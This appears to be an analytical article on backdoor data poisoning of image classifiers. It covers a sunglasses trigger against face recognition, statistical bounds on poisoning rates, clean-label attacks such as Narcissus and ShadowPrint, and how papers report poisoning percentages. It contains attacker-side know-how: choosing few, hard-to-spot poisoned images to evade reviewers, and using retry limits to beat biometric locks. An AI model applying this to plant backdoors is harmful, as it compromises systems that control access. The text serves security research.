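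### Wrong keys and the confidence threshold

If any sunglasses could activate the backdoor, coworkers would set it off by accident and other intruders could use it. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the success rate with a wrong key. This is the share of images with a different trigger that the network still assigned to the target person, excluding images that really showed the target. The rate was 0 percent in every experiment, including tests with other pairs of glasses.

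This also makes it unlikely that the network gives the target's name to any face with something unusual on it. The baseline trigger rate was probably close to zero, since the target is one name chosen at random from 1,283.

A wrong-key rate of 0 percent covers only the keys the experimenters tried. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found working substitutes without seeing the original trigger or the training data. They put a noise-removing network in front of a poisoned classifier and smoothed out its responses, then computed image changes to fool the combination. Those changes often contained visible patches of colour related to the trigger. A person cropped out a patch, or copied its colour, and pasted the result onto other images, where it worked about as well as the original trigger or better. The procedure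 did not break clean classifiers. The experiments used patch triggers on other image datasets, so the result may not carry over fully to glasses.

Glasses also have the weakness that a defender can guess them. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tried to identify accessories such as green sunglasses or a red hat from a compromised network. Their method's top five guesses included the right accessory 74 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for a brute-force search.

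An attacker wants a trigger that still works when its appearance changes slightly, as glasses do when a camera sees them from a different angle each time. *BELT* (2023) measures a backdoor's "exclusivity" on a scale from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that only the exact original trigger works, which would make the backdoor useless with glasses.

Chen and colleagues also used a stricter definition of success than most papers. A face recognition system that controls a door should refuse to guess, so they counted a match only if the network gave the name a probability above 0.85. Their attack success rate is

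Pr[ f(T(x)) = t and p(t) > 0.85 ]

where p(t) is the probability that the network assigns to the target for the triggered image. If the target comes out on top with a probability of 0.7, this counts as a failure, whereas the usual definition would count it as a success. A rate of 90 percent here could therefore be higher under the usual definition. For wrong keys they dropped the threshold, so that even a hesitant match would count against the attack.

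### Real glasses and real cameras

To test the attack with real glasses, Chen and colleagues took 50 photographs of five friends, photographing each from five angles in black sunglasses and in red-framed reading glasses. They tested one person at a time and used the other four people's 20 photographs in the same glasses as poison, so the network was never trained on the test person's face. They then added up to 180 digitally edited images in which the glasses were faint, for a total of 20 to 200 poisoned images.

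The attack's success rate depended heavily on who wore the glasses. With the sunglasses, two people reached 100 percent on DeepID after 40 poisoned images, while the other three were still below 100 percent after 200. The reading glasses were less effective, as thin frames had been in the digital tests, but with 80 poisoned images they succeeded at least 20 percent of the time for every wearer. Success also depended on the network. One person in reading glasses reached 100 percent on VGG-Face with 20 poisoned images but not on DeepID with 200.

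Each of these rates comes from five photographs, so it can only be a multiple of 20 percent. "At least 20 percent" means at least one photograph worked. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 55 percent.

As in the digital tests, real sunglasses worked better than reading glasses, but the attack needed more poisoned images than those tests suggested. Digitally, 57 images were enough for a success rate of about 90 percent. With real sunglasses and 200 images, the average over five people was at most 88 percent, because three of them had at least one failure. The real sunglasses were also a different pair from the digital ones. Chen and colleagues found that the attacker needed real photographs as well as edited images. An insider would therefore need accomplices to pose in the glasses, and would have to label their photographs with the target's name.

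*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* calls these results "mixed". In its own experiments with sunglasses and a bandana, networks trained on edited images responded to the real objects about as often as to edited ones. But that study poisoned up to 40 percent of a small dataset of ten people, whereas 200 images in 600,000 is 0.03 percent. Its networks may have had enough examples to learn a looser version of the trigger. The trigger's position also mattered. Earrings were a weak trigger, apparently because the networks concentrate on the centre of the face, and the earrings' success rate rose from 69 to 99 percent when the experimenters digitally moved them there.

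### What a 90 percent success rate is worth

An insider who adds more images raises the success rate but also the risk of discovery. Suppose that a reviewer catches each poisoned image with probability q, independently of the others, and that one catch ruins the attack. The chance that the attack survives review and then works on the first attempt is

p × (1 − q)ⁿ

where n is the poison count and p the attack success rate. Take 57 images with a success rate of 90 percent, and suppose generously that 577 images would give 100 percent. If q is 1 percent, the smaller attack works 51 percent of the time and the larger one 0.3 percent. The larger attack is better only if the reviewer misses all but about 1 in 5,000 poisoned images. Catches are unlikely to be fully independent in practice, since a reviewer who opens the target's folder may see many of the images at once, but that is also easier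 to avoid with fewer of them.

A success rate below 99 percent matters less still if the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.25% | 14% | 31% | 53% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
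| 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.999% | almost 100% |

With two attempts, a trigger that works 90 percent of the time reaches the conventional 99 percent success rate. If the system allowed ten attempts, an intruder would have about a 50 percent chance of getting in with the attack that has a 7.25 percent success rate, which Chen and colleagues say "almost fails".

Real systems do allow several attempts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, permit five consecutive failures for a biometric login, or ten if the system can detect masks, photographs and similar fakes, which face recognition systems must do. After that, the system has to wait at least 30 seconds before each attempt, up to a total of 100. An attacker whose trigger works 7.25 percent of the time would almost certainly get in before the limit, though using all 100 attempts would take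 at least 45 minutes. Detecting fakes would probably not help, since the attacker is a live person in ordinary glasses. NIST's requirement that biometrics be combined with a physical device would help, because the attacker would also have to steal the device.

The number of login attempts can understate the number of photographs. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), published by FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login products, allows a system to take several pictures before it accepts or rejects someone. It also mentions a product that permits five such decisions before it asks for a PIN or another method. FIDO Alliance warns that the ordinary false accept rate can't be used to judge the risk from a dedicated attack, because it is measured with people who make no effort to impersonate anyone. NIST wants such ordinary false matches to occur at most once in 10,000 tries, and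 a trigger that works 7.25 percent of the time succeeds 725 times as often as that limit.

The formula fails when a person's attempts all succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose a trigger works 20 percent of the time because it always works for one person in five and never for the others. A random intruder then has a 20 percent chance of getting in, whether they try once or a hundred times. More generally, if p varies between people, a random intruder's chance of getting in within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over those people, which is never higher than the table's figure and usually lower.

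If the trigger instead works from only one of five camera angles, an intruder who fails and holds the same pose will keep failing, while one who tries all five angles will succeed by the fifth attempt. The formula for independent attempts wrongly gives both a 67 percent chance of success within five attempts. The physical tests suggest that person and angle both matter, but five photographs per person are too few to separate their effects. The calculation hardly applies at a guarded door, because the guard may stop the intruder after one failure.

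## A statistical account of why few poisoned images can suffice

Chen and colleagues backdoored a face recognition network with 57 poisoned images among 600,000. So few were enough because hardly any of the clean photographs conflicted with them. The trigger was a pair of purple sunglasses, and a photograph of someone without the sunglasses is no evidence about how to label a face with them. The poisoned images have to outweigh only the clean images that contain the trigger, and there may be almost none.

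Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical version of this argument in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. In their analysis, a backdoor's effectiveness depends jointly on the distribution of clean images, the size and direction of the change the trigger makes, and the poisoning rate.

### Rare and common triggers

The following illustration simplifies a formula from their proofs. Suppose that a share π of clean images happens to contain the trigger, and that a share ρ of the training set is dirty-label poison. An ideal learner has unlimited data and gives each image the label that is most common among training images like it. The poisoned images all have the target label. In the worst case for the attacker, the clean images that contain the trigger all have other labels. The ideal learner then assigns triggered images to the target class if

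ρ > (1 − ρ)π

If ρ is 0.1 percent and π is 0.01 percent, the odds in favour of the target class are 0.001 / (0.999 × 0.0001), or about 10 to 1. In a training set of 50,000 images, this is 50 poisoned images against about 5 clean ones. The learner gives the target label a probability of 91 percent, but the attack success rate is 100 percent because the learner always outputs the most likely label.

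The classifier now gets wrong only the clean images that contain the trigger, so the clean-accuracy cost is at most π, or 0.01 percentage points. The backdoor can therefore work almost perfectly with almost no loss of clean accuracy. When the trigger is rare, the learner has two separate tasks, and what it learns about triggered images does not affect how it classifies the rest.

The two tasks conflict when the trigger is common in clean images. Suppose the trigger is any pair of sunglasses, and 2 percent of the clean photographs show people wearing them (π = 0.02). The attacker then needs a poisoning rate above π / (1 + π), or 1.96 percent, and a successful attack could lower clean accuracy by up to 2 percentage points. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attack in which some unaltered images set off the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a higher poisoning rate raised both the attack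 success rate and the loss of clean accuracy, although the loss stayed slight.

The poisoning rate ρ also limits the clean-accuracy cost. An ideal learner changes its prediction for an image only if the poison resembling that image outweighs the clean evidence for the correct label. Summing over all images shows that this learner's clean-accuracy cost can't exceed ρ / (1 − ρ), whatever the trigger. That limit is 1.01 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 1 percent and 5.3 at 5 percent.

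None of this carries over directly to clean-label poison, which contains no triggered trucks labelled "horse".

### Faint triggers

A faint trigger causes the same conflict as a common one, because ordinary variation between images can imitate it. As a second illustration, suppose that the trigger raises some property of an image, such as the brightness of one corner, by s standard deviations, and that the property follows a normal distribution among clean images. The ideal learner assigns an image to the target class if the property is more than s/2 + L/s standard deviations above the clean average, where L = ln((1 − ρ)/ρ). With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, this gives

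- attack success rate = Φ(s/2 − L/s)
- clean-accuracy cost ≤ Φ(−s/2 − L/s)

Each cell of the table shows the success rate, followed by the maximum cost in percentage points.

| Trigger strength s | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% / under 0.01 | 10% / 0.05 | 46% / 1.8 |
| 3 | 21% / 0.01 | 49% / 0.12 | 78% / 1.3 |
| 4 | 61% / 0.01 | 80% / 0.08 | 93% / 0.54 |
| 6 | 97% / under 0.01 | 98.7% / 0.01 | 99.6% / 0.04 |

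An attacker with a strong trigger can reach a high success rate with very few poisoned images. With a trigger of strength 3, poisoning ten times as many images raises the success rate from 49 to 78 percent, but it also raises the maximum loss of clean accuracy tenfold, to 1.3 percentage points. A stronger trigger improves both figures, although a reviewer is more likely to notice it.

### The bounds

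Wang and colleagues consider two classes, one of them the target. The attacker poisons each training image with probability ρ by adding a fixed change to it and giving it the target label. The attacker picks images from both classes, so if the classes are equally common, half of the poisoned images are still correctly labeled.

They assume that images in each class become rarer with distance from the class average, and that a small change in a predicted probability changes the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, only slightly. For their results about very large training sets, they also assume that error falls at the same rate as data is added, whether or not the data contains poison.

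Let s now be the size of the trigger, and r the trained model's average error on new data from the same poisoned mixture. Let h be the share of clean images in a class that lie at least s/4 from the class average in the trigger's direction (for whichever class has the larger share). Then

- error on clean images ≤ r/(1 − ρ) + C × (h/(1 − ρ))^α
- error on triggered images ≤ r/ρ + C × (h/ρ)^α

The constants C and α depend on the loss function. Both equal 1 if the error is the absolute difference between the model's probability and the ideal probability. The bounds hold if the trigger is at least four times as large as the gap between the class averages along the trigger's direction.

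h plays the role of π because it measures how often clean images stray as far as the trigger would move them. The terms in r depend on each task's share of the data. If r is 0.001 and the poisoning rate is 5 percent, the term for triggered images adds at most 0.02 to their error. At a rate of 0.1 percent it adds up to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, because the model could be wrong on every triggered image and still have a tiny average error. Clean images make up nearly all of the data, so their error is always close to r. A low poisoning rate therefore protects clean accuracy but may lower the attack success rate.

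Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the error. If clean images are common in the region where triggered images fall, more training data cannot remove the error on clean and triggered images.

The best trigger of a given size points in the direction in which clean images vary least. For normally distributed data, the necessary size grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training images, so going from 50,000 images to 5 million would require a trigger about 19 percent larger. If clean images do not vary at all in some direction, as when a corner pixel is always black, a trigger of any size works in that direction, given enough data.

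These results use a loose definition of success. The backdoored model's errors on clean and triggered data must stay within some constant multiple of a clean model's error as the training set grows. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, object that the constant could be very large. If it were 50, a model with an error of 1 percent on clean images and 50 percent on triggered ones would qualify, even though its attack success rate would be far below 99 percent.

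### Experiments with trigger strength and direction

Wang and colleagues first tested the theory on 100 artificial data points in two dimensions, at a poisoning rate of 20 percent. They tried triggers of three lengths at five angles. Longer triggers gave lower errors, and the error on triggered points was smallest when the trigger pointed in the direction in which the data varied least, which was at right angles to the line between the class averages.

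They then put a small square in the bottom-right corner of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and varied its pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. The poisoning rate was 5 percent, and the classifier was a ResNet, a common type of deep image network. The table gives the results in percent.

| Pixel value | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 82 | 89 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| MNIST, attack success rate | 72 | 91 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
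| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 82 | 81 | 87 | 90 | 93 |
| CIFAR-10, attack success rate | 51 | 62 | 80 | 87 | 99 |

As the theory predicts, a stronger trigger improved both measures. But faint triggers reduced clean accuracy far more than they would for an ideal learner, which would lose at most 5.3 points at this poisoning rate. With the faintest triggers, the networks' clean accuracy was 17 points lower than with the strongest trigger on MNIST and 11 points lower on CIFAR-10.

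The MNIST result is especially hard to explain with the theory. The corner is black in every clean digit, so a pixel value of 1 there is enough to identify a triggered digit, and with enough data the attack should succeed without harming accuracy. The network apparently learned to detect the difference only some of the time. Because the two tasks are perfectly separable in the data, the obstacle must lie in the network or its training.

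### The number of poisoned images

With unlimited data, an ideal learner can identify exactly which images contain the trigger and how often each label occurs with it, but a real network must learn from a limited number of examples that the trigger is what the poisoned images have in common.

In a simple model, an image has 10,000 features besides the trigger, and each occurs independently in half of all images. After 5 poisoned images, about 310 of these features have appeared in all of them and could predict the target label as well as the trigger does. About 10 such features remain after 10 images, and probably none after 20. The number of clean images does not affect this calculation, which suggests that the poison count matters more than the poisoning rate. The model also suggests that the success rate rises fairly suddenly, since each extra poisoned image roughly halves the number of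 features that fit as well as the trigger.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove a version of this for learners that fit their training data perfectly. A sufficient number of poisoned examples is of the order of

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered examples on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a type of model can label in every possible way. The size of the clean training set does not appear, so the necessary share of poison can shrink towards zero as that set grows. Experiments that vary the size of the training set can test this directly.

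The formula is useless as an estimate, though. A linear classifier of MNIST images has a VC dimension of 785, so a failure rate of 3.3 percent would require around 24,000 poisoned images, before applying any constant factor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, 400 were enough for logistic regression to reach a failure rate no higher than that.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack can succeed as the poisoning rate approaches zero, and suggest that the answer depends on the data and the learning algorithm. Peinemann and colleagues prove that one poisoned example can suffice for linear classifiers and some neural networks if it is large enough. For a linear classifier, the size their theorem requires grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so an attacker may not be able to make an image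 that large, but much smaller examples were enough in their experiments. They did not study whether a filter for unusual data would catch the example.

### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum define "memorization capacity" as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which a type of model can give arbitrary labels while still classifying ordinary data perfectly. They prove that a backdoor is possible in their setting if and only if this capacity is at least 1 for the available triggers. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at the same time.

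Suppose a linear classifier takes d input values but the clean data varies in only m dimensions. The classifier's memorization capacity is then at least d − m, because it can put any weight on the unused dimensions without affecting its predictions on clean data. If d is sufficiently larger than m, a random pattern works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the clean data.

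The capacity can also be zero. If clean data fills the whole region in which a linear classifier operates, any change to the boundary between the classes misclassifies some of that data. But Manoj and Blum require a perfect fit to both clean and poisoned examples, so this rules out only backdoors that do not reduce clean accuracy. An attacker who accepts some loss of accuracy may still succeed.

Large neural networks can fit even random labels, so a lack of capacity probably does not protect them from backdoors. Capacity is not enough to determine how many poisoned images an attack needs, because a network that can represent a backdoor may not learn it from 10 images.

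### Data augmentation and training

Developers often alter training images at random so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant details. A common method for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel border to each image and then crops a random 32×32 square. A 3×3 trigger patch flush with the corner of the original image survives intact in only 25 of the 81 possible crops, or 31 percent. In the other crops, the network trains on a truck labelled "horse" with part of the patch or none of it. This weakens the trigger and adds wrong labels to images that look clean. The effect is limited because training uses each image many times, with a new random crop each time.

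The training method also affects how strong the trigger has to be. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a simple model that uses fixed features of the data with one that adapts a feature to the poisoned data. An attacker who uses a hundredth as much poison needs a trigger 10 times as strong with fixed features, but only 3.2 times as strong with the adapted feature. In both cases the clean-accuracy cost is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so it is tiny when that share is small.

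The experiments used MNIST's 3s and 8s, mostly with artificial data that matched the digits' averages and variation. When 1 percent of one class (0.5 percent of the training set) was poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97 percent of the time with the adapted feature and 15 percent with fixed ones. The ideal-learner rule can't explain this gap, because the data, trigger and poisoning rate were the same.

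### Comparison with observed curves

Wang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on MNIST, using a 2×2 square with a pixel value of 5. The results are again in percent.

| Poisoning rate | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 95 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 94 | 91 | 42 |
| Attack success rate | 41 | 92 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

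Clean accuracy barely changed until poisoned images made up most of the training set, as one would expect if the two tasks hardly overlap.

The success rates fit less well. No clean digit contains the trigger, so π is zero and any amount of poison should give a success rate of 100 percent. With 0.1 percent poison (60 images if the experiment used the full training set), the actual rate was 41 percent. A more visible trigger needs less poison. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry reproduced the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15 percent, were enough to make it very effective.

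*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) derives a formula for its own attack. If each poisoned image pushes the model towards the target class independently of the others, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of poisoned images, while the loss of clean accuracy grows in proportion to the poisoning rate. Other attacks do not follow a simple exponential curve. On MNIST, a failure rate of 59 percent with 60 images would imply 0.5 percent with 600, but the actual rate was 8 percent. With Chen and colleagues' large black-framed glasses, a success rate of 7.25 percent with 57 images would imply 53 percent with 577, but the actual rate was above 90 percent. Their confidence threshold may account for part of this faster rise.

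Seddik and Seddik's model implies a more gradual rise in success rate. Under their formula, for a classifier with a clean accuracy of 93 percent, a 90 percent success rate requires about 50 times as much poison as a 10 percent success rate with the same trigger. The formula also caps the attack's success rate on that classifier at about 98.5 percent, however strong the trigger is.

The theories predict which changes help an attacker better than they predict how many images the attacker needs. For normally distributed data, Wang and colleagues prove that triggers above a certain size succeed and triggers below a quarter of that size fail, but their proof does not settle what happens in between.

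The threshold also varies between triggers and networks, and this variation would be hard to predict from the data alone. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), a wave pattern was extremely effective on CIFAR-10 with 2 percent poisoning, while a "random square" had only middling success even at impractically high poisoning rates. On a dataset of flower photographs, attacks meant to make a network mistake one class for another succeeded 54 percent of the time against one network, 37 percent against a second and 13 percent against a third.

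## Clean-label attacks and the question of what the percentage is a percentage of

Clean-label attacks are harder than dirty-label ones because a network can recognise a correctly labelled horse without the trigger. Training adjusts a network most in response to images it gets wrong. A truck labelled "horse" keeps producing a large error until the network learns the trigger, whereas the error on a real horse shrinks once the network can recognise horses. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by restricting the plain patch attack on CIFAR-10 to images of the target class. With the patch on 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images, the attack success rate exceeded 50 percent for only one of the ten classes, whereas about 75 images were enough when the labels were changed.

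Attackers accept this handicap because wrong labels are easy to find. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, including 100 dirty-label images, starting with those whose labels it rated least probable. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, over 30 times as many as a random sample of 300 would contain on average. A person looking through those 300 would see several obviously wrong labels. When they ran the same check on their own clean-label attack, they found no clearly mislabelled images among the poisoned images.

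"Clean" describes only the label. A reviewer may still notice a checkerboard in the corner of a correctly labelled image of a horse, so clean-label papers often also limit how much the attacker may change each pixel.

### Making the image harder to recognise

Tsipras and colleagues made each picture harder to classify from its content, so that the trigger became the easiest clue to its label. One method used an image generator to move each picture a fifth of the way towards a picture of another class. The other computed a small change to the pixels that made a separately trained classifier misclassify the picture. The limit on this change works out at about 5 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. With both methods, they then added the trigger and kept the correct label.

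They poisoned 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or 5,000 images of one class, which is 0.04 to 10 percent of the training set. The computed pixel changes worked better than the generator. With 75 poisoned images (0.15 percent) and a fully visible trigger, the pixel changes gave a success rate above 50 percent for half of the classes.

A fainter trigger, which changed pixel values by only 16, failed with 75 images of dogs but worked with 300. Random cropping and flipping during training made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Tsipras and colleagues therefore put a copy in each corner, after which cropping and flipping helped the attack. They also tested the networks trained on the faint trigger with the full-strength trigger, which almost always succeeded if the faint one worked more than 20 percent of the time. The complete version of the attack needed at least 300 images, or 0.6 percent of the training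 set.

Clean accuracy was 92 percent with cropping and flipping and 87 percent without. The attack had no apparent effect on it until the experimenters poisoned all 5,000 images of a class. The network then relied entirely on the trigger to recognise that class and misclassified every ordinary image of it. Losing one class in ten lowers overall accuracy by about nine points, so a clean-label attacker who controls a whole class has a reason to leave some of its images unpoisoned.

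Another measurement supports the competing-evidence explanation. Tsipras and colleagues measured the network's error on the poisoned training images with and without the trigger. With the trigger, the error was as low as on clean images or lower, but without it the error remained high throughout training, because the network had learned the trigger instead of the content.

The attacker in these experiments knew the network's architecture and training procedure and had data like the victim's. When the attacker instead prepared the images with a different architecture and a different dataset of the same ten classes, the attack was less effective but still far better than the plain patch.

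### A trigger that resembles the target class

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) redesigns the trigger and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. An arbitrary square has no connection with horses, so the network needs many examples to learn one. The attacker instead computes a single faint pattern that makes a network more confident in classifying horse images as horses. The pattern acts as a concentrated version of the features by which networks recognise the class, so the poisoned images only have to strengthen an existing association.

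The attacker needs a substitute for the victim's network in order to compute the pattern. Zeng and colleagues trained one on public images of other classes and then briefly on examples of the target class. The pattern changes each colour value by at most 16 in the poisoned images and at most 48 at test time. The table gives the results. For PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs, the share of the target class is based on the average class size.

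| Dataset | Poison count | Share of training set | Share of target class | Attack success rate | Clean-accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 97.36% | 0.39 points |
| PubFig | 3 | 0.024% | about 2% | 99.89% | 0.36 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 85.81% | 0.17 points |

With the same 25 CIFAR-10 images, a plain patch succeeded 88.12 percent of the time when the labels were changed and 2.60 percent when they were correct. The label-consistent attack succeeded 3.21 percent of the time, which is unsurprising because its complete version needed 300 images.

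Zeng and colleagues also argue that papers on clean-label attacks should report clean accuracy on the target class, since all the poison goes there and a victim could compare accuracy across classes. In *BadNets*, the traffic-sign backdoors lowered accuracy on the target class much more than the average suggested. Narcissus did not lower target-class accuracy on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on birds, the target class, was 94.10 percent with the attack and 93.60 percent without it.

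It is less clear how often the trigger would fool a clean model. A computed pattern can do so, and Huang and colleagues' pattern reached 74.82 percent before any poisoning. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44 percent for a clean CIFAR-10 model, about what ordinary mistakes would produce, but they give only this one figure alongside attacks that use several triggers. If they measured it with a different trigger from the one that reached 97.36 percent, some of that success may not come from the poison.

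### Choosing which images to poison

Some horses are hard to recognise even in unedited photographs, because they are partly hidden or seen from an odd angle. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the trigger on those photographs. Its attacker supplies the data for one class and sees neither the other classes nor the victim's network. The paper's examples are a local supplier of photographs of a regional plant species and a user who submits their own face to a recognition system.

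This attacker passes the images through a publicly available network trained on other data, which turns each into a list of numbers describing its content. For each image x, the attacker calculates

s(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, xᵢ)

where x₁ to x_k are the k most similar images in the class (50 in the experiments) and d is one minus the cosine similarity of two lists. A high score means that the image looks unlike the rest of its class. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores.

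Nguyen and colleagues tried three existing triggers on CIFAR-10. Each table cell gives the percentage success rate with randomly chosen images, then with selected ones.

| Trigger | 250 images (5% of class, 0.5% of set) | 500 images (10%, 1%) | 1,000 images (20%, 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 30.8 / 90.0 | 45.0 / 92.1 | 78.3 / 99.3 |
| Blended picture | 28.9 / 47.7 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 44.3 / 67.8 |
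| Wave pattern | 50.3 / 81.7 | 60.5 / 85.4 | 78.5 / 90.5 |

For all three triggers, 250 selected images worked better than 1,000 random ones. The main results omit clean accuracy, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as a constraint every attack must satisfy. The patch, which gained most, is also the easiest trigger for a reviewer to see. A filter that ranks images by how badly a classifier fits them would probably bring the selected images to the reviewer's attention, even though their labels would be correct.

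Selection helped less on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. With a fifth of the target class poisoned, selection raised the patch's success rate against the same type of network from 6.13 percent to at most 21.33 percent. The public network had been trained on ordinary photographs, which resemble CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles more than they resemble road signs.

Nguyen and colleagues also reran Narcissus on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images and averaged three runs. It succeeded 56.16 percent of the time with random images, 89.65 percent with hard ones and 13.06 percent with easy ones. The result for random images is 41 points below the 97.36 percent that Zeng and colleagues reported for the same number of images and type of network. A different target class or test-time trigger strength might explain the gap, but the gap suggests that 97.36 percent is a favourable result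 for 25 images rather than a typical one.

### Two denominators

Many clean-label papers divide the poison count M by N_t, the size of the target class, instead of by N, the size of the training set. The resulting percentage is larger by a factor of N/N_t, which equals the number of classes if all classes are the same size. For example, 25 CIFAR-10 images are 0.05 percent of the training set and 0.5 percent of one class.

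A clean-label attacker who alters existing images can poison only one class. This limits the poisoning rate, and the limit falls as the number of classes rises.

| Dataset | Training images | Images per class | Poisoning rate for a whole class | Poisoning rate for a tenth of a class | 25 images as a share of one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 0.1% | 5% |
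| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 5% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,281,167 | about 1,280 | about 0.1% | 0.01% | 2% |

A poisoning rate of 1 percent therefore means a tenth of a class on CIFAR-10 and an entire class on CIFAR-100, and it is out of reach on ImageNet-1K. A clean-label attack on ImageNet-1K at 0.01 percent and one on CIFAR-10 at 1 percent both poison a tenth of a class, which is 128 and 500 images respectively, even though the rates differ by a factor of a hundred. An attacker who adds new images instead of altering existing ones can exceed the ceiling, but only by enlarging the class. To reach 10 percent on CIFAR-100, they would have to add about 5,560 images to a class of 500.

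Narcissus shows how the choice of denominator can mislead even within one paper. Its abstract gives the poisoning rate as 0.5 percent of the target class and 0.05 percent of the training set. Both figures are right for CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack also poisoned 0.05 percent of the training set, but that was 10 percent of the target class.

The share of the training set is the better measure for an outsider who must get images into a large collection, because it indicates how much of the collection they have to reach. The share of the class indicates how many clean horses offset the triggered ones when the network learns what a horse is. The share of the class also matters more if one supplier provides the whole class, as in Nguyen and colleagues' scenario, because the supplier's share of the training set then depends mostly on how many other classes there are.

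A reviewer's chance of opening a poisoned image also depends on which images they sample. If 25 images in the CIFAR-10 training set are poisoned, a reviewer who opens 100 random images from the whole set has a 5 percent chance of opening at least one of them. If they open 100 from the target class, the chance is 40 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, with 50 poisoned images in a target class of 500, a reviewer who opens 100 images from that class is almost certain to open a poisoned one. They would still have to notice something wrong with a correctly labelled picture.

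Neither percentage can replace the poison count, but readers can calculate both if a paper gives M, N and N_t. Nguyen and colleagues come close to providing this information by stating each budget as a share of both the class and the training set.

### A rate with two meanings in one paper

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), a paper on a defence, defines the poisoning rate in its main text as a share of the whole training set, with a default of 10 percent. An appendix redefines it for clean-label attacks as a share of the target class. At a rate of 10 percent, two such attacks, the wave pattern and the label-consistent attack, reached only 48.18 and 1.78 percent success. The main comparison therefore uses a rate of 50 percent for both, and their success rates on CIFAR-10 without a defence are 70.50 and 95.44 percent.

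On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.1 thus means 5,000 images for a dirty-label attack and 500 for a clean-label one. A rate of 0.5 in the target class means 2,500 images, or 5 percent of the training set. The wave pattern's 48.18 percent fits this reading, since Nguyen and colleagues measured 60.5 percent with 500 random images, though on a different network. For Narcissus, the default presumably also means 500 images, 20 times as many as Zeng and colleagues used.

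The paper tests the wave pattern on CIFAR-100, where a clean-label attack cannot poison 10 percent of the training set because the target class makes up only 1 percent of it. Yet someone who reads only the main text would conclude that the clean-label attacks did poison 10 percent of the training set.

Zhu and colleagues had a good reason to raise the poisoning rate, since an attack that succeeds 1.78 percent of the time without a defence cannot be used to test whether the defence works. But the higher rate makes the attack stronger than one with a realistic poisoning budget, and the change of denominator hides how much stronger it is.

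### ShadowPrint at 0.01 percent

*Poison in the Well* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called ShadowPrint and tests it at the smallest poisoning rates, 0.01 and 0.05 percent. These rates amount to 5 and 25 images in either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and 10 and 50 in Tiny ImageNet. In a clean-label attack, the lower rate is 0.1 percent of a class in CIFAR-10, 1 percent in CIFAR-100 and 2 percent in Tiny ImageNet.

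ShadowPrint blends a pattern into the whole image. Before poisoning, the attacker adjusts the pattern on a substitute network until all triggered images produce similar values in the network's last layer, whatever they depict. The paper proposes to minimise the average similarity, but that would push the images apart, so presumably the attack maximises it. The poisoned images then only have to attach the target label to a group that the network already tends to form. This may also be why the attack works with correct labels, since the pattern affects the last-layer values more than the object pictured does.

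Feng and colleagues describe three attackers, all limited to about 0.05 percent of the training set:

- A1 knows the victim's architecture and part of the training data.
- A2 knows part of the training data but not the architecture.
- A3 knows neither and works with a substitute network and data from elsewhere.

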